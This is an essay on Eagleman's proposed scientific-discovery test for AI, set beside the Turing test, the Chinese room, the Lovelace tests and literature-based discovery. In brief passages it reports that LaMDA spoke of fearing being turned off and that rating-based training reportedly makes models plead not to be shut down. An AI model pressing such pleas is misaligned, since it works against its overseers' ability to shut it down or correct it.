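# David Eagleman's scientific discovery test for machine intelligence

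## Tests of machine intelligence and machine discovery before 2023

The neuroscientist David Eagleman proposed the scientific discovery test in May 2023 as a way to decide whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is truly intelligent. He described it first in a podcast episode and a week later in a preprint. He argued that a truly intelligent system should be able to make scientific discoveries, which he sorted into two levels. A Level 1 discovery combines facts scattered across the published literature. A Level 2 discovery requires a new framework or model of the world, which is then tested against the evidence, as with Einstein's and Darwin's theories. Eagleman counts only Level 2 discoveries as proof of human-level intelligence.

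People had been proposing tests for thinking machines since 1950. From the 1980s, a largely separate group of researchers searched the scientific literature for findings that nobody had noticed, with increasing help from computers. A Stanford physicist combined these two lines of work in 2018.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one based on a party game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine in the man's place as with the man. In modern versions, known as the Turing test, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to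 pick the person.

Turing did not offer the game as a detector of inner experience. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and wanted one in clearer words. Typing keeps looks and voice out of it, and the interrogator can ask about nearly anything. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. (The sample answer to the sum comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is off by 100, which fits his later remark that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose.)

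Turing also expected the conversation to be fairly demanding. One critic, Professor Jefferson, had said that nobody could call a machine the equal of a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of felt emotion. Turing answered that an examiner could question the machine about its sonnet, asking, for example, why it compared someone to a summer's day and whether a spring day would do as well. Oral examiners already use such questions to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes.

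Machines have now gone well past that. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 three-party games of up to five minutes with 284 participants. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, against 23% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. *Who are you?* (2026), which reviews the results so far, cites both that 73% and a simpler game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot and spotted the bots only 60% of the time.

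GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their scores depended heavily on the persona they were given. The winning instructions told the model to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. This weakens the case for reading the result as a measure of intelligence, because the persona changed the model's manner and not its abilities. Jones and Bergen also found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

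### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) attacked the assumption that right answers are enough to show understanding. He had in mind a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying, the program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story. Enthusiasts took this to be literal understanding.

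Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first purely by shape. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back in response to the shapes he receives. Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a script (in Schank's case, background knowledge about restaurants), the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers. After a while he gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

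The man in Searle's thought experiment also answers questions about stories in English, and to an outside observer his answers look equally good in both languages. But he understands only the English. In Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle concluded that running the program cannot be what produces understanding, in him or in the computer.

The first reply Searle took up, which he had heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, scratch paper and stock of symbols, understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorize all of it and work outdoors. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing going on within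 him does either, which defenders of the reply deny. Searle in turn accused them of begging the question, since their only reason for attributing understanding to the system was that it gave the right answers.

If Searle is right, two systems could both pass the Turing test while only one of them understood anything. His argument applies to any test based only on a program's output, so it would apply equally to a program that printed a correct new theory of physics.

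### The Lovelace tests

A more practical complaint is that the Turing test rewards the wrong kind of engineering. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) observed that people who build programs for the test knowingly design them to trick the judges. They blamed the structure of the test, which they thought was bound "to cultivate tricksters".

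Bringsjord and colleagues named their alternative after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing had already answered her remark by saying that machines often surprised him, largely because he did his calculations in a hurry. Bringsjord and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the machine to surprise its own designer, who should be the hardest person to surprise. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the formal definition. The machine must produce an output through processes it can repeat, which rules out hardware flukes. The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain the output by pointing to the machine's architecture, store of knowledge and core functions.

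Bringsjord applied this standard to his own work. He helped program Brutus, which wrote short fiction convincing enough to suggest real literary depth. He told PRI (2013) that Brutus had "a certain bag of tricks" for that effect, and that a machine that does what its programmers set it up to do is not creative.

In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl (2014) reported the criticism that no machine can pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone with the resources to build a machine could, with enough time, also explain what it did. If the machine learns, they could work out which data led to its output. This did not trouble Bringsjord, who told Vice that if intelligence includes truly autonomous free will, it was extremely hard to see how machines would ever have it.

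The test can also be too easy. Turing had allowed for machines whose own builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because they had built them by experiment. If "cannot explain" means only that nobody has yet traced how the machine produced its output, an opaque machine can pass whether or not it originates anything of interest. The critics are right that no machine can pass if the phrase means that nobody could ever explain the output.

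Riedl's own version still requires the machine to create something, but drops the requirement that its designers be unable to explain how it did so. A human evaluator picks a type of artifact, such as a story or a painting, and sets constraints in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a love story with an alien kidnapping, a heroine who rescues the planet and a talking cat. The evaluator must agree that what the machine makes is of the right type and meets every constraint. A referee who knows the art form can reject requests that an average person could not meet. The artifact is not judged on beauty, and amateur quality is enough.

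Riedl's test gives each machine a score. Each evaluator starts with a task that has one constraint, then sets a new task with two, then three, and stops at the machine's first failure. If evaluator *i* stops at task number *nᵢ*, and there are |*H*| evaluators, the machine scores Σ*nᵢ*/|*H*|. A machine that fails with three evaluators at the fourth, sixth and eighth tasks scores 6. (Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but that number is one lower.) The test deliberately has no pass mark. According to Riedl, no story generator in 2014 could handle complex constraints. Any current chatbot can write the talking-cat story in seconds, but the scoring provides no way to decide whether that makes it intelligent.

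### Findings hidden in the literature

All these tests depend on a person's judgment, whereas a scientific claim has to hold up in an experiment. By the 1980s there was a good example of how one might derive such a claim from published literature.

In 1986 Don Swanson, who worked on information retrieval at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow in the cold. No one had proposed this in print. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes how he reached the idea. Articles on Raynaud's included a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. Swanson then searched work on those blood factors for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.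 Together the two findings suggested the hypothesis, but researchers who knew the first were not reading the literature that contained the second.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, turned this into a general pattern. One body of literature links A (fish oil) to B (blood viscosity), and another links B to C (Raynaud's). The two must be complementary, meaning that together they imply a link between A and C. They must also be "noninteractive", meaning that neither cites the other and no third paper cites both, so quite possibly nobody has considered them together. Swanson and Smalheiser pointed out that the chain proves nothing by itself. It identifies a link that may be worth testing.

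A controlled trial at Albany Medical College tested Swanson's fish oil prediction in 32 Raynaud's patients. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (Swanson, 1989) reports that the investigators concluded fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The trial was small and its conclusion hedged, but the result was in the direction he had predicted. A second prediction gained more support. In 1988, Swanson used eleven indirect connections to link magnesium deficiency with migraine, and by 1996 more than twelve research groups had reported evidence in favor.

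Swanson and Smalheiser wrote software, ARROWSMITH, that took the titles of articles on A and on C from the medical database MEDLINE and listed the words common to both, leaving out some 5,000 uninformative ones. A person then had to decide which shared words meant anything, which they thought took a high level of subject expertise. A later attempt at full automation suggests why. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that started from Raynaud's and ranked everything indirectly linked to it by the number of those links. Fish oil came 1,025th. On the list for migraine, magnesium came 166th. A computer could easily generate the right hypothesis, but it ranked many others higher. This is Level 1 discovery in Eagleman's sense, and in Swanson's day the hard part, judging which links mattered, still required a person.

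By 2019 a computer could do more of the choosing. Anubhav Jain, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collected 3.3 million abstracts of materials science papers, published in more than 1,000 journals between 1922 and 2018. According to Berkeley Lab, an algorithm called Word2vec, which had not been taught any materials science, turned each of about 500,000 distinct words into a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors, and arithmetic on the vectors picks up relations between them. For example, subtracting NiFe (a ferromagnetic alloy) from "ferromagnetic" and adding IrMn gives "antiferromagnetic".

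The team was looking for thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. They ranked compounds by how close each one's vector lay to the vector for the word "thermoelectric". A compound never tried as a thermoelectric can rank high if it shares enough neighboring words with compounds that have been tried, so these words serve as Swanson's B. The researchers then calculated the power factor, a measure of thermoelectric performance, for the top ten candidates. All ten were slightly above the average for known thermoelectrics, and the top three beat 95% of them.

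They also tested the method using only abstracts from before a chosen year. The top predictions appeared in later studies four times as often as materials picked at random. Researchers had since found three of the five best candidates from the literature up to 2008, and the other two contained rare or toxic elements. The basic idea of a rediscovery test is to withhold everything after a certain date and see whether a machine can arrive at what people found next.

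These are good results, but random choice is a low bar because chemists don't pick materials at random. The power factors were also calculated rather than measured. A prediction counted as a success if the material appeared in a later study, so the algorithm may have been partly forecasting what researchers would study next. The method found new members of an existing category, "thermoelectric".

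### Zhang's new law of nature

Shou-Cheng Zhang, a physicist at Stanford, wanted a more ambitious test. In Stanford News' *Stanford AI recreates chemistry's periodic table of elements*, from 2018, he objected that a machine can pass the Turing test only by reproducing "all of our human irrationalities", which he thought a poor use of programmers' time. Jones and Bergen's later games support him to some extent, since one interrogator judged a witness to be human because it had made an error. Zhang proposed testing instead whether an AI could "beat humans in discovering a new law of nature", but said one should first check whether it could repeat some of the great discoveries people had already made.

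His group started with the periodic table. In *Atom2Vec*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea behind Word2vec, treating compounds as sentences and atoms as words. Their program was given only the chemical formulas of about 60,000 inorganic compounds from a database, with no information about the compounds' properties. It split each formula into atoms and their environments. From Bi₂Se₃, for example, it recorded that bismuth occurs as two atoms alongside three of selenium, and that selenium occurs as three atoms alongside two of bismuth. Counting these pairs across the database gives a table with a row for each element and a column for each environment. Elements with similar rows can stand in for one another. Potassium and sodium, for example, both combine with chlorine, which makes their rows more alike.

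Most of that table is empty, and two similar elements may share no environment. The researchers therefore compressed it with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that reduces a large table to a few columns while keeping its main patterns. After compression, two elements that share no environment can still count as similar if their environments tend to host the same atoms. The result was a vector of 20 numbers for each element.

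When the researchers grouped 34 main-group elements by the similarity of their vectors, the alkali metals clustered together, as did the alkaline earth metals, the halogens and the oxygen family. Zhou and colleagues wrote that the groups were exactly those of the periodic table, which slightly overstated the result because Groups III, IV and V landed in one larger cluster. The vectors did capture chemical information, since in a separate task a neural network predicted the formation energy of nearly 10,000 crystals better with them than with the elements' positions in the periodic table.

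Zhang counted this as the first step, in which a machine repeats a famous human discovery. But the program had a much easier problem than Dmitri Mendeleev did. It worked from a modern database with many compounds that nobody knew in 1869, when Mendeleev published his table. The researchers could recognize its clusters as columns of the periodic table because they already had one. Mendeleev had to come up with the arrangement, and he trusted it enough to leave gaps for undiscovered elements and predict their properties. Atom2Vec could not have done that, since it gives no vector to an element that appears in no known compound.

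## The 2023 proposal and how it compares with the Turing test

David Eagleman is a neuroscientist and author at Stanford University who studies how the workings of the brain relate to experience. He presented his proposal in *Is AI truly intelligent?* (2023), an episode of *Inner Cosmos*, the podcast he hosts. On the episode's web page, Eagleman gives the preprint's title as *A Proposed Test for Human-level Intelligence in AI*. The argument below follows the episode's transcript.

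Eagleman opens the episode by asking whether ChatGPT is thinking or only moving zeros and ones around "like a giant garage door opener". He distinguishes intelligence from sentience (the ability to feel things such as pleasure and pain) and from consciousness (awareness of oneself and one's surroundings). He calls the differences important but sets them aside for the rest of the episode. This causes some confusion later, because much of the discussion is about whether ChatGPT has an inner life, while the test he proposes is only for intelligence.

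### Why fluent text proves little

A friend of Eagleman's in Silicon Valley asked ChatGPT to turn a capital D flat side down, slide a J underneath and say what it looked like. When ChatGPT answered that it looked like an umbrella, the friend was amazed and took this for three-dimensional reasoning. Eagleman pointed out that the puzzle is one of the oldest examples in psychology classes on visual imagery and appears on thousands of web pages, so ChatGPT had probably been trained on both the question and its answer. Eagleman calls what the friend thought he had seen "conceptualization", which means forming a new idea rather than repeating or recombining what people have written.

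The obvious way to check is to use unpublished puzzles. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 100 people and a range of models 60 puzzles of the same kind, 48 of them new. On a scale up to 5, people averaged 2.85, GPT-5 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. Older models did badly, including some released well after Eagleman's episode. So he was probably right about the ChatGPT of 2023, but memory cannot explain how the best later models solve these puzzles. Working through the problem in text seems to matter a lot, since GPT-5's average fell to 2.04 at its minimum reasoning setting.

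Eagleman's next example is Blake Lemoine, a programmer at Google. In June 2022 Lemoine asked the company's chatbot LaMDA what it was afraid of, and it gave an eloquent answer about being turned off. He told Google's leadership in a memo that he thought it was sentient, and Google fired him. Eagleman attributes the answer to training. Developers have thousands of people rate a model's answers thumbs up or thumbs down, and the model learns to produce more of what they liked. According to Eagleman, researchers have shown that this training makes models more likely to ask people not to turn them off. He gives no details of how Google trained LaMDA, so his explanation shows only that a model can make such a plea without feeling fear. That is still enough to undercut Lemoine's claim, which rested on little besides the conversation.

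Listeners also contribute to the problem by supplying meaning themselves. In the 1940s the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film of simple moving shapes, and people who watch it can hardly avoid seeing intentions and feelings in them. Eagleman thinks something similar happens with language. A word like "justice" or "suffering" compresses a great deal of meaning, which the listener fills in from their own experience. We usually assume that the speaker meant what we filled in, and we assume the same of a machine.

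The evidence Eagleman spends the most time on is a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that summarizes short sections of a book, then summarizes the summaries, and so on. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the model reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 section summaries, then to seven summaries of longer passages, and finally to 116 words. Eagleman, who majored in literature, noticed that the summary of Act I described Romeo as locked in his room and no longer in love with Rosaline. In the play, Romeo tells his friend Benvolio that he is "out", Benvolio asks whether he means out of love, and Romeo replies that he is out of favor with the woman he loves. Romeo is therefore still in love with Rosaline, and miserable over her. In Eagleman's reading, he is in love with being in love, which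 is why he falls so hard for Juliet later in the same act.

Eagleman caught a real mistake, but the example is weaker than he makes it sound. OpenAI's engineers had reported that only 5% of the model's summaries were rated as highly as the average human summary, though Eagleman assumed they were pleased with this one because it was still on their website. OpenAI also noted that the sample books were in GPT-3's training data. Romeo's pining for Rosaline is in any study guide, so a model that simply repeated what people had written about the play should have got this right. The mistake is evidence that GPT-3 did not understand the scene, but it is also some evidence against Eagleman's picture of a machine that finds and mimics whatever humans have already worked out.

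The other failures on his list also come from models from 2023 or earlier. He said they could not write an original joke, because an LLM picks one word after another while a comedian starts from the ending and works backwards. They also did not understand other people's jokes, and they struggled to say whether President Biden's head comes with him when he walks into a room. When the computer scientist Yejin Choi told ChatGPT that six shirts take six hours to dry in the sun and asked how long thirty would take, it answered thirty hours. Eagleman attributed these failures to the lack of a model of the world, or of what it is like to be a human in it.

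Eagleman warned that such lists go out of date quickly, since models had recently overcome many of their problems with mathematics in a "shockingly brief time". By 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks were arguing in *Nature* that some AI systems perform comparably to experts, as reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The point about jokes is also much weaker now, because a model that writes out its reasoning first can choose the punchline before telling the joke.

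### From one kind of discovery to two

Eagleman thought existing tests could not distinguish intelligence from a clever mashup. He said AI was "way beyond" the Turing test, and that writing Riedl's story with the talking cat was trivial for ChatGPT.

Eagleman's claim that AI had surpassed the Turing test was premature. More than a year later, Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, said only that language models "appear to be able to pass some public Turing tests", and Jones and Bergen's three-player result came in 2025. His claim that AI had also surpassed the original Lovelace test depends on a loose description of that test. He says it requires original work that the machine was not explicitly designed to produce, but leaves out the difficult requirement that the machine's designers be unable to explain the result.

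Eagleman's argument doesn't depend on either claim. He objects that people can be impressed by a conversation or a story for bad reasons, which would be true even if no machine had passed any test. He wanted a test that was more powerful and "probably easier to judge", and settled on scientific discovery.

Eagleman credits an earlier version to a scientist whose name appears in the automatic transcript as "Shaocheng Xiang", very probably Shou-Cheng Zhang, whose group built Atom2Vec. As Eagleman remembers it, the proposal was that AI will be as smart as humans on the day it can make real discoveries. Eagleman agreed with the general idea but thought "discoveries" was too broad. Stanford News reported that Zhang disliked the Turing test because it was subjective, and a new law of nature can be judged less subjectively than a conversation.

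Eagleman explains why with an imaginary question to ChatGPT about which kind of drug would best bind to a certain receptor and set off a cascade that suppresses a particular gene. Suppose ChatGPT gives a brilliant answer that no scientist has ever known. It may only have read millions of times more than any human, but we would naturally assume that it had done some extraordinary reasoning.

Eagleman pictures a large biomedical library where the facts behind an answer are scattered. One is in a journal on a nearby shelf, another is seven stacks away, and a third is in a 1979 book on a bottom shelf across the building. A researcher is unlikely to find all three and consider them together. An LLM can connect facts that seem to fit, regardless of where they were shelved. Connecting facts in this way is Level 1 discovery, the kind Swanson made with fish oil.

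Eagleman doesn't count Level 1 as evidence of human-level intelligence, but he expects LLMs to be "awesome" at it. He thinks it could be enormously useful and might even put many scientists out of work. A busy scientist collects only a handful of puzzle pieces in a lifetime and hopes that some of them fit.

Turing might have been less quick to discount working out the consequences of what is already known. In 1950 he wrote that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the fallacy of assuming that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. People who believe this, he wrote, will see no merit in merely working out those consequences.

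Level 2 discovery needs conceptualization, in which a scientist first imagines a model of the world and only then compares it with the evidence. Eagleman's main example is the young Albert Einstein asking himself what it would be like to catch up with a beam of light and ride it. No set of papers contained the answer. Einstein tried out a model in which time runs differently depending on how fast you are going, then worked backwards to see whether it could be correct. In another example, Charles Darwin thought about the species he could see and then imagined all those he couldn't, because they had died out. This gave him a model in which most species fail and the survivors are those whose mutations gave them some advantage.

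Eagleman adds that most meaningful science works this way, even on a much smaller scale. He had wondered whether time really runs in slow motion for people in fear of their lives, saw that two hypotheses could explain the experience, and thought of an experiment to tell them apart. His team built a wristband that flashes information at a set speed, strapped it on volunteers and dropped them from a 150-foot tower into a net. If fear speeds up perception, a falling person should be able to read a display that flashes too fast to read on the ground. If they can't, the slow motion has to come from something else, such as the way they remember the fall. Eagleman thought that an LLM could not have come up with this experiment unless someone had already written it down.

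The wristband example matters because, if it counts as Level 2, a machine could reach that level by doing what a good graduate student does. Hardly any scientists have done anything like special relativity, but many have devised a clever way to choose between two hypotheses.

Eagleman also points out that scientists question the papers they read rather than just collecting facts from them. They ask why a graph's horizontal axis stops at thirty, and whether the trend would have reversed beyond that point. They notice when a paper omits a rival hypothesis or a graph looks too perfect. One of his mentors, Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, assumed he should disbelieve 25% of what he read. Eagleman says that, by some estimates, half of the results in certain fields cannot be reproduced.

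Eagleman uses the unreliability of published findings to separate human reading from what LLMs do, but it is also a problem for Level 1. If a quarter of published findings are wrong, and the errors are independent, then three findings are all correct only about 42% of the time (0.75³). If half are wrong, the figure is about 13%. A machine that combined findings without judging which ones to doubt would produce many false discoveries. Good Level 1 work therefore seems to need some of the critical judgment that Eagleman associates with human scientists.

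Eagleman expects the two levels to have "blurry boundaries", so people won't always know whether a model has pieced together scattered facts or come up with a new framework. He doesn't think there is anything magical about how humans do it, since presumably we also run algorithms, on biological hardware, though nobody has worked out what they are. He thinks machines might reach Level 2 in a week or in a century, and was sure only that the AI of May 2023 had not reached it.

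Turing had a similar doubt about human originality. He answered the objection that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

### The two tests side by side

| | Turing test | Scientific discovery test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether a machine's typed conversation can pass for a person's | Whether a machine can form a new framework and find a way to check it |
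| Who judges | An average interrogator | Eagleman names nobody; presumably scientists in the field |
| Does deception help? | Yes. Turing expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic | Not with the experiment, though a Level 1 result might pass for Level 2 |
| Would an average person pass? | Yes, since people set the standard | No |
| Is there a procedure? | Yes, in outline: hidden players, typed questions, about five minutes | No |
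| Is there a pass mark? | Fooling the interrogator as often as a man does; the 70 per cent figure was only a forecast | No, apart from reaching Level 2 |

The clearest advantage of Eagleman's test over the Turing test is that it is harder to pass by deception. Jones and Bergen's winning models relied on a persona, which would have no effect on whether a drug binds to a receptor.

Nearly everyone fails Eagleman's test, and his wording leaves it unclear whether passing is required for intelligence. He says that a truly intelligent system should be able to make discoveries, which makes discovery a requirement and would exclude most people. Later he says that once AI generates new ideas and frameworks "we will have matched human intelligence". This makes discovery sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, which is much easier to defend, but it also means we can conclude very little from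 a machine's failure. Chen and colleagues insist, as Daily Nous reports, that we should not demand more of machines than of each other, and we credit other people with general intelligence from their behavior and conversation, without waiting for a theory.

A more practical problem is that the test has no procedure. Eagleman doesn't specify the field, the number of attempts, or how much a human may help. He also doesn't say whether the machine must choose its own question, although he supplied the question in his own example of Level 2. His claim that the test is easier to judge is partly right. An experiment can show whether a discovery is true but not which level it belongs to, and Eagleman himself says the level will often be hard to determine.

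The test also doesn't help answer the question that opened the episode. Eagleman criticizes the Turing test partly because it can't show whether an AI is "experiencing an inner life", but if a machine produced a better theory of gravity, we still wouldn't know whether it had one. He says that a system with no idea of what it is like to be human might still be sentient in some other way. His test couldn't detect this. When he described the proposal again a couple of months later, in remarks reported by the Utah news outlet KSL, he spoke only of when he would consider AI to be intelligent.

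### Rapaport's defense of Turing

Eagleman treats the Turing test as a failed detector of intelligence. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, doesn't discuss Eagleman, but he answers this kind of dismissal in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), arguing that the test was never meant to detect intelligence. On his reading, Turing deliberately replaced the question of whether a machine was "really" intelligent with the question of how people would and should react to one that seemed intelligent.

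Rapaport compares the test to a televised cooking contest, where the winner is whoever the judges liked best. A dish with blue cheese will do badly with a judge who hates blue cheese, however good it is. Rapaport thinks that intelligence, like cooking, has no independent gold standard, apart from a vague comparison with humans.

The outcome then depends heavily on the judge. Rapaport separates credulous judges, who have a friendly chat and notice nothing odd, from incredulous ones, who know what intelligence involves and probe for it. He thinks LLMs have clearly won over the credulous public but not the incredulous judges. He lists eighteen things an incredulous judge might look for, including making one's own plans, acting without a prompt, revising beliefs and having a model of the world. In January 2026 he thought LLMs lacked many of these, but he admitted that they were improving almost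 daily and might already have some. He and Eagleman therefore largely agree about the machines but disagree about what Turing's test was for.

Eagleman and Rapaport both use Heider and Simmel's experiment with moving shapes. Eagleman treats it as a reason to distrust the judges. Rapaport accepts that calling an LLM intelligent reveals more about us than about the LLM, but he thinks this is why the Turing test matters. In his view, people will treat fluent machines as intelligent whatever the experts say, and they need to learn to do it critically. When he once searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI overview described Grier as an actor, a comedian and an associate professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was rather impressed until he found out that the professor was a different David Alan Grier.

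This seems right as a reading of Turing, but it defends the test by narrowing its purpose. If the test is only about how we respond to machines, Eagleman can still look for another way to measure what they can do. A better reply to him is that a demanding judge can catch parroting. Turing compared his game to an oral examination for this reason, and McCarty and Morales's new puzzles rely on much the same idea. The friend with the umbrella asked an easy question and didn't follow up, so that example doesn't involve a demanding judge.

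Rapaport's other main argument, that only output counts in judging intelligence, is more of a problem for Eagleman. We don't inspect each other's neurons before deciding that someone is clever. To Rapaport, saying that an LLM only predicts the next word is like saying that he is only firing neurons when he is also writing an essay. In his view, if mindless "donkey work" can meet every standard that an incredulous judge sets, it is enough for intelligence.

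Eagleman cannot accept this, because his two levels differ in how the machine got its result. The same theory would be Level 1 if the machine found the pieces in the library, and Level 2 if it imagined a new world and worked backwards. A judge who can't see inside the machine could search the literature for the pieces instead. But Eagleman's warning about the umbrella puzzle applies here too, because with trillions of words in the training data, it is hard to be sure that nobody has written the idea down before.

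## Reception, objections and later versions of the test

Few people seem to have taken up Eagleman's test. Most of its press coverage came from one evening in Utah, and scholarly citations of the preprint are hard to find. The researchers who later proposed similar tests appear to have arrived at the idea independently.

On 2 April 2024 Eagleman gave the keynote in the Natural History Museum of Utah's lecture series. Pacenza (2024) wrote in a preview for the museum, *What Does Artificial Intelligence Mean for Humans?*, that Eagleman would reveal a replacement for the Turing test. KSL then reported the test and its two levels, quoting only Eagleman. He told the audience he had proposed it "a couple of months ago", though the preprint was already more than ten months old. Eagleman also rebroadcast the 2023 episode when he took a week off for his birthday, citing its "ongoing relevance".

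### What Eagleman has said since

Before the lecture, Eagleman told Pacenza that AI was extraordinarily good at piecing together what people already know, but that he did not yet believe it could create new knowledge. He was wary of his own judgment because at a series of TED talks a year earlier he had heard several claims about what AI could not do, and machines had since done all of those things.

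In the lecture, Eagleman said that LLMs "might be just as creative as we are", because both they and brains are good at remixing ideas. According to KSL, he said they were bad at "filtering the things that humans would care about". This was a real concession, since in 2023 he had put the dividing line at having new ideas in the first place.

A year later, in *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, Eagleman (2025) interviewed Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn. Gopnik thinks it is a category mistake to treat an LLM as an intelligent agent. She compares LLMs to writing, print and libraries, which let people learn from other people. The Berkeley library contains far more knowledge than she does, but she is the one who knows things. Eagleman largely agreed. He and some colleagues had been asking models strange scientific questions and pressing them for hypotheses.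 He found the answers creative but considered them interpolations between things people already knew. He did not think a model could go beyond human knowledge as Einstein had. He expected that to change once AI agents could run experiments in the real world, and suggested revisiting the question in 2028.

In *Will AI build us into better humans?* (September 2025), Eagleman said that "we have created a new intelligent species", though its intelligence was not exactly the human type. This is hard to reconcile with his test for true intelligence, which in his view no machine had passed. He was probably using the word more loosely in the episode. His main examples there were games. AlphaGo, for instance, found good moves in Go that nobody had thought of in 2,500 years of play. Those moves were all legal under the existing rules, so they don't amount to a new framework.

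Eagleman returned to the test on Kevin Kelly and Dan Pink's podcast, in an episode recorded in 2025 and released the following February (Kelly and Pink, 2026, *David Eagleman on Brain Science*). He said he hoped to see a machine pass it within 25 years. When Kelly and Pink pressed him for a bet that could be settled, he bet that an AI would be named co-recipient of a Nobel Prize within the same period. That is easier to check than Level 2, but it measures something else, because it depends on whether the committee is willing to name a machine. Eagleman remarked that one could already call AlphaFold, the protein-structure program behind a recent prize, a co-author in a sense. A similar program could win him the bet without proposing a new framework.

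His position in April 2026 was much the same. On The Diary Of A CEO (2026), he called AI "massively creative" but said it could not select the best of what it produced. The host, Steven Bartlett, countered that he had given Google's Gemini model the thumbnails from four past tests on YouTube, and it had picked the winner every time. Eagleman replied that the model might be relying on something odd, such as the amount of green in the picture, and could go badly wrong on the next one. He also said that a system trained on what exists is "never going to get the new thing at the edge". Although he was talking about hit songs, "never" is much stronger than his 2023 view that Level 2 might be a week or a century away.

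In July 2026, Eagleman interviewed the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about artificial general intelligence, and in the episode notes he still directs listeners to the preprint (Eagleman, 2026). He does not appear to have said that a machine has passed the test.

### Most people would fail it

Little has been written about the test directly, so the objections quoted below come from critics who were not writing about Eagleman.

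Hardly anyone would pass Eagleman's test, so a machine's failure shows little about its intelligence. According to Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues went further in a general defense of LLMs, writing that we credit individual people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" than current models already provide.

Gopnik's work suggests the best reply. She told Eagleman about a four-year-old who wondered why the clock on Berkeley's bell tower was so high up and decided it must be so that the students and children couldn't break it. Presumably nobody had told him this. His explanation is wrong but makes sense, and Gopnik thinks children are very good at producing explanations like it. Children also test their explanations. When small children get into everything, she says, they are collecting data that they can use to change their minds. If that counts as Level 2 discovery on a small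 scale, nearly everyone has done it by the age of five.

This keeps the test from excluding most people, but it also makes it much easier to pass. A machine would only have to think of a sensible explanation and find a way to check it, much as Eagleman did with his wristband.

Other authors avoid the problem by giving discovery a higher label. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book on the mathematics of deep learning, describes three tests, named after Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing and Karl Popper. A system passes the Wiener test if it can correct itself and gain new empirical knowledge on its own. The book redefines the Turing test as a test of whether a system can create and understand abstract concepts or has only memorized statistics. The Popper test, the closest to Eagleman's, is whether a system can form new theories and verify them by experiment or logic.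 The book calls only the Turing test a test of human-level intelligence, and uses "scientist-level" for the Popper test. *The Einstein Test* (2025) goes further and treats the ability to produce something like special relativity as a sign of superintelligence. Both labels seem better than Eagleman's "human-level".

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, questions the idea of general intelligence. It points out that the history of intelligence testing in the twentieth century shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one sort of thing. If it isn't one thing, a discovery test measures the ability to make discoveries, and calling a machine that passes "truly intelligent" adds very little.

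### A theory from the Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room objection applies to discoveries as well as conversation, and Eagleman can hardly dismiss it, because he has used the Chinese room himself. KSL reports that he described it to an audience in Utah to show that ChatGPT doesn't understand what it is saying, and then offered scientific discovery as the better test. He doesn't seem to have explained why the objection wouldn't also apply to a machine that made a discovery.

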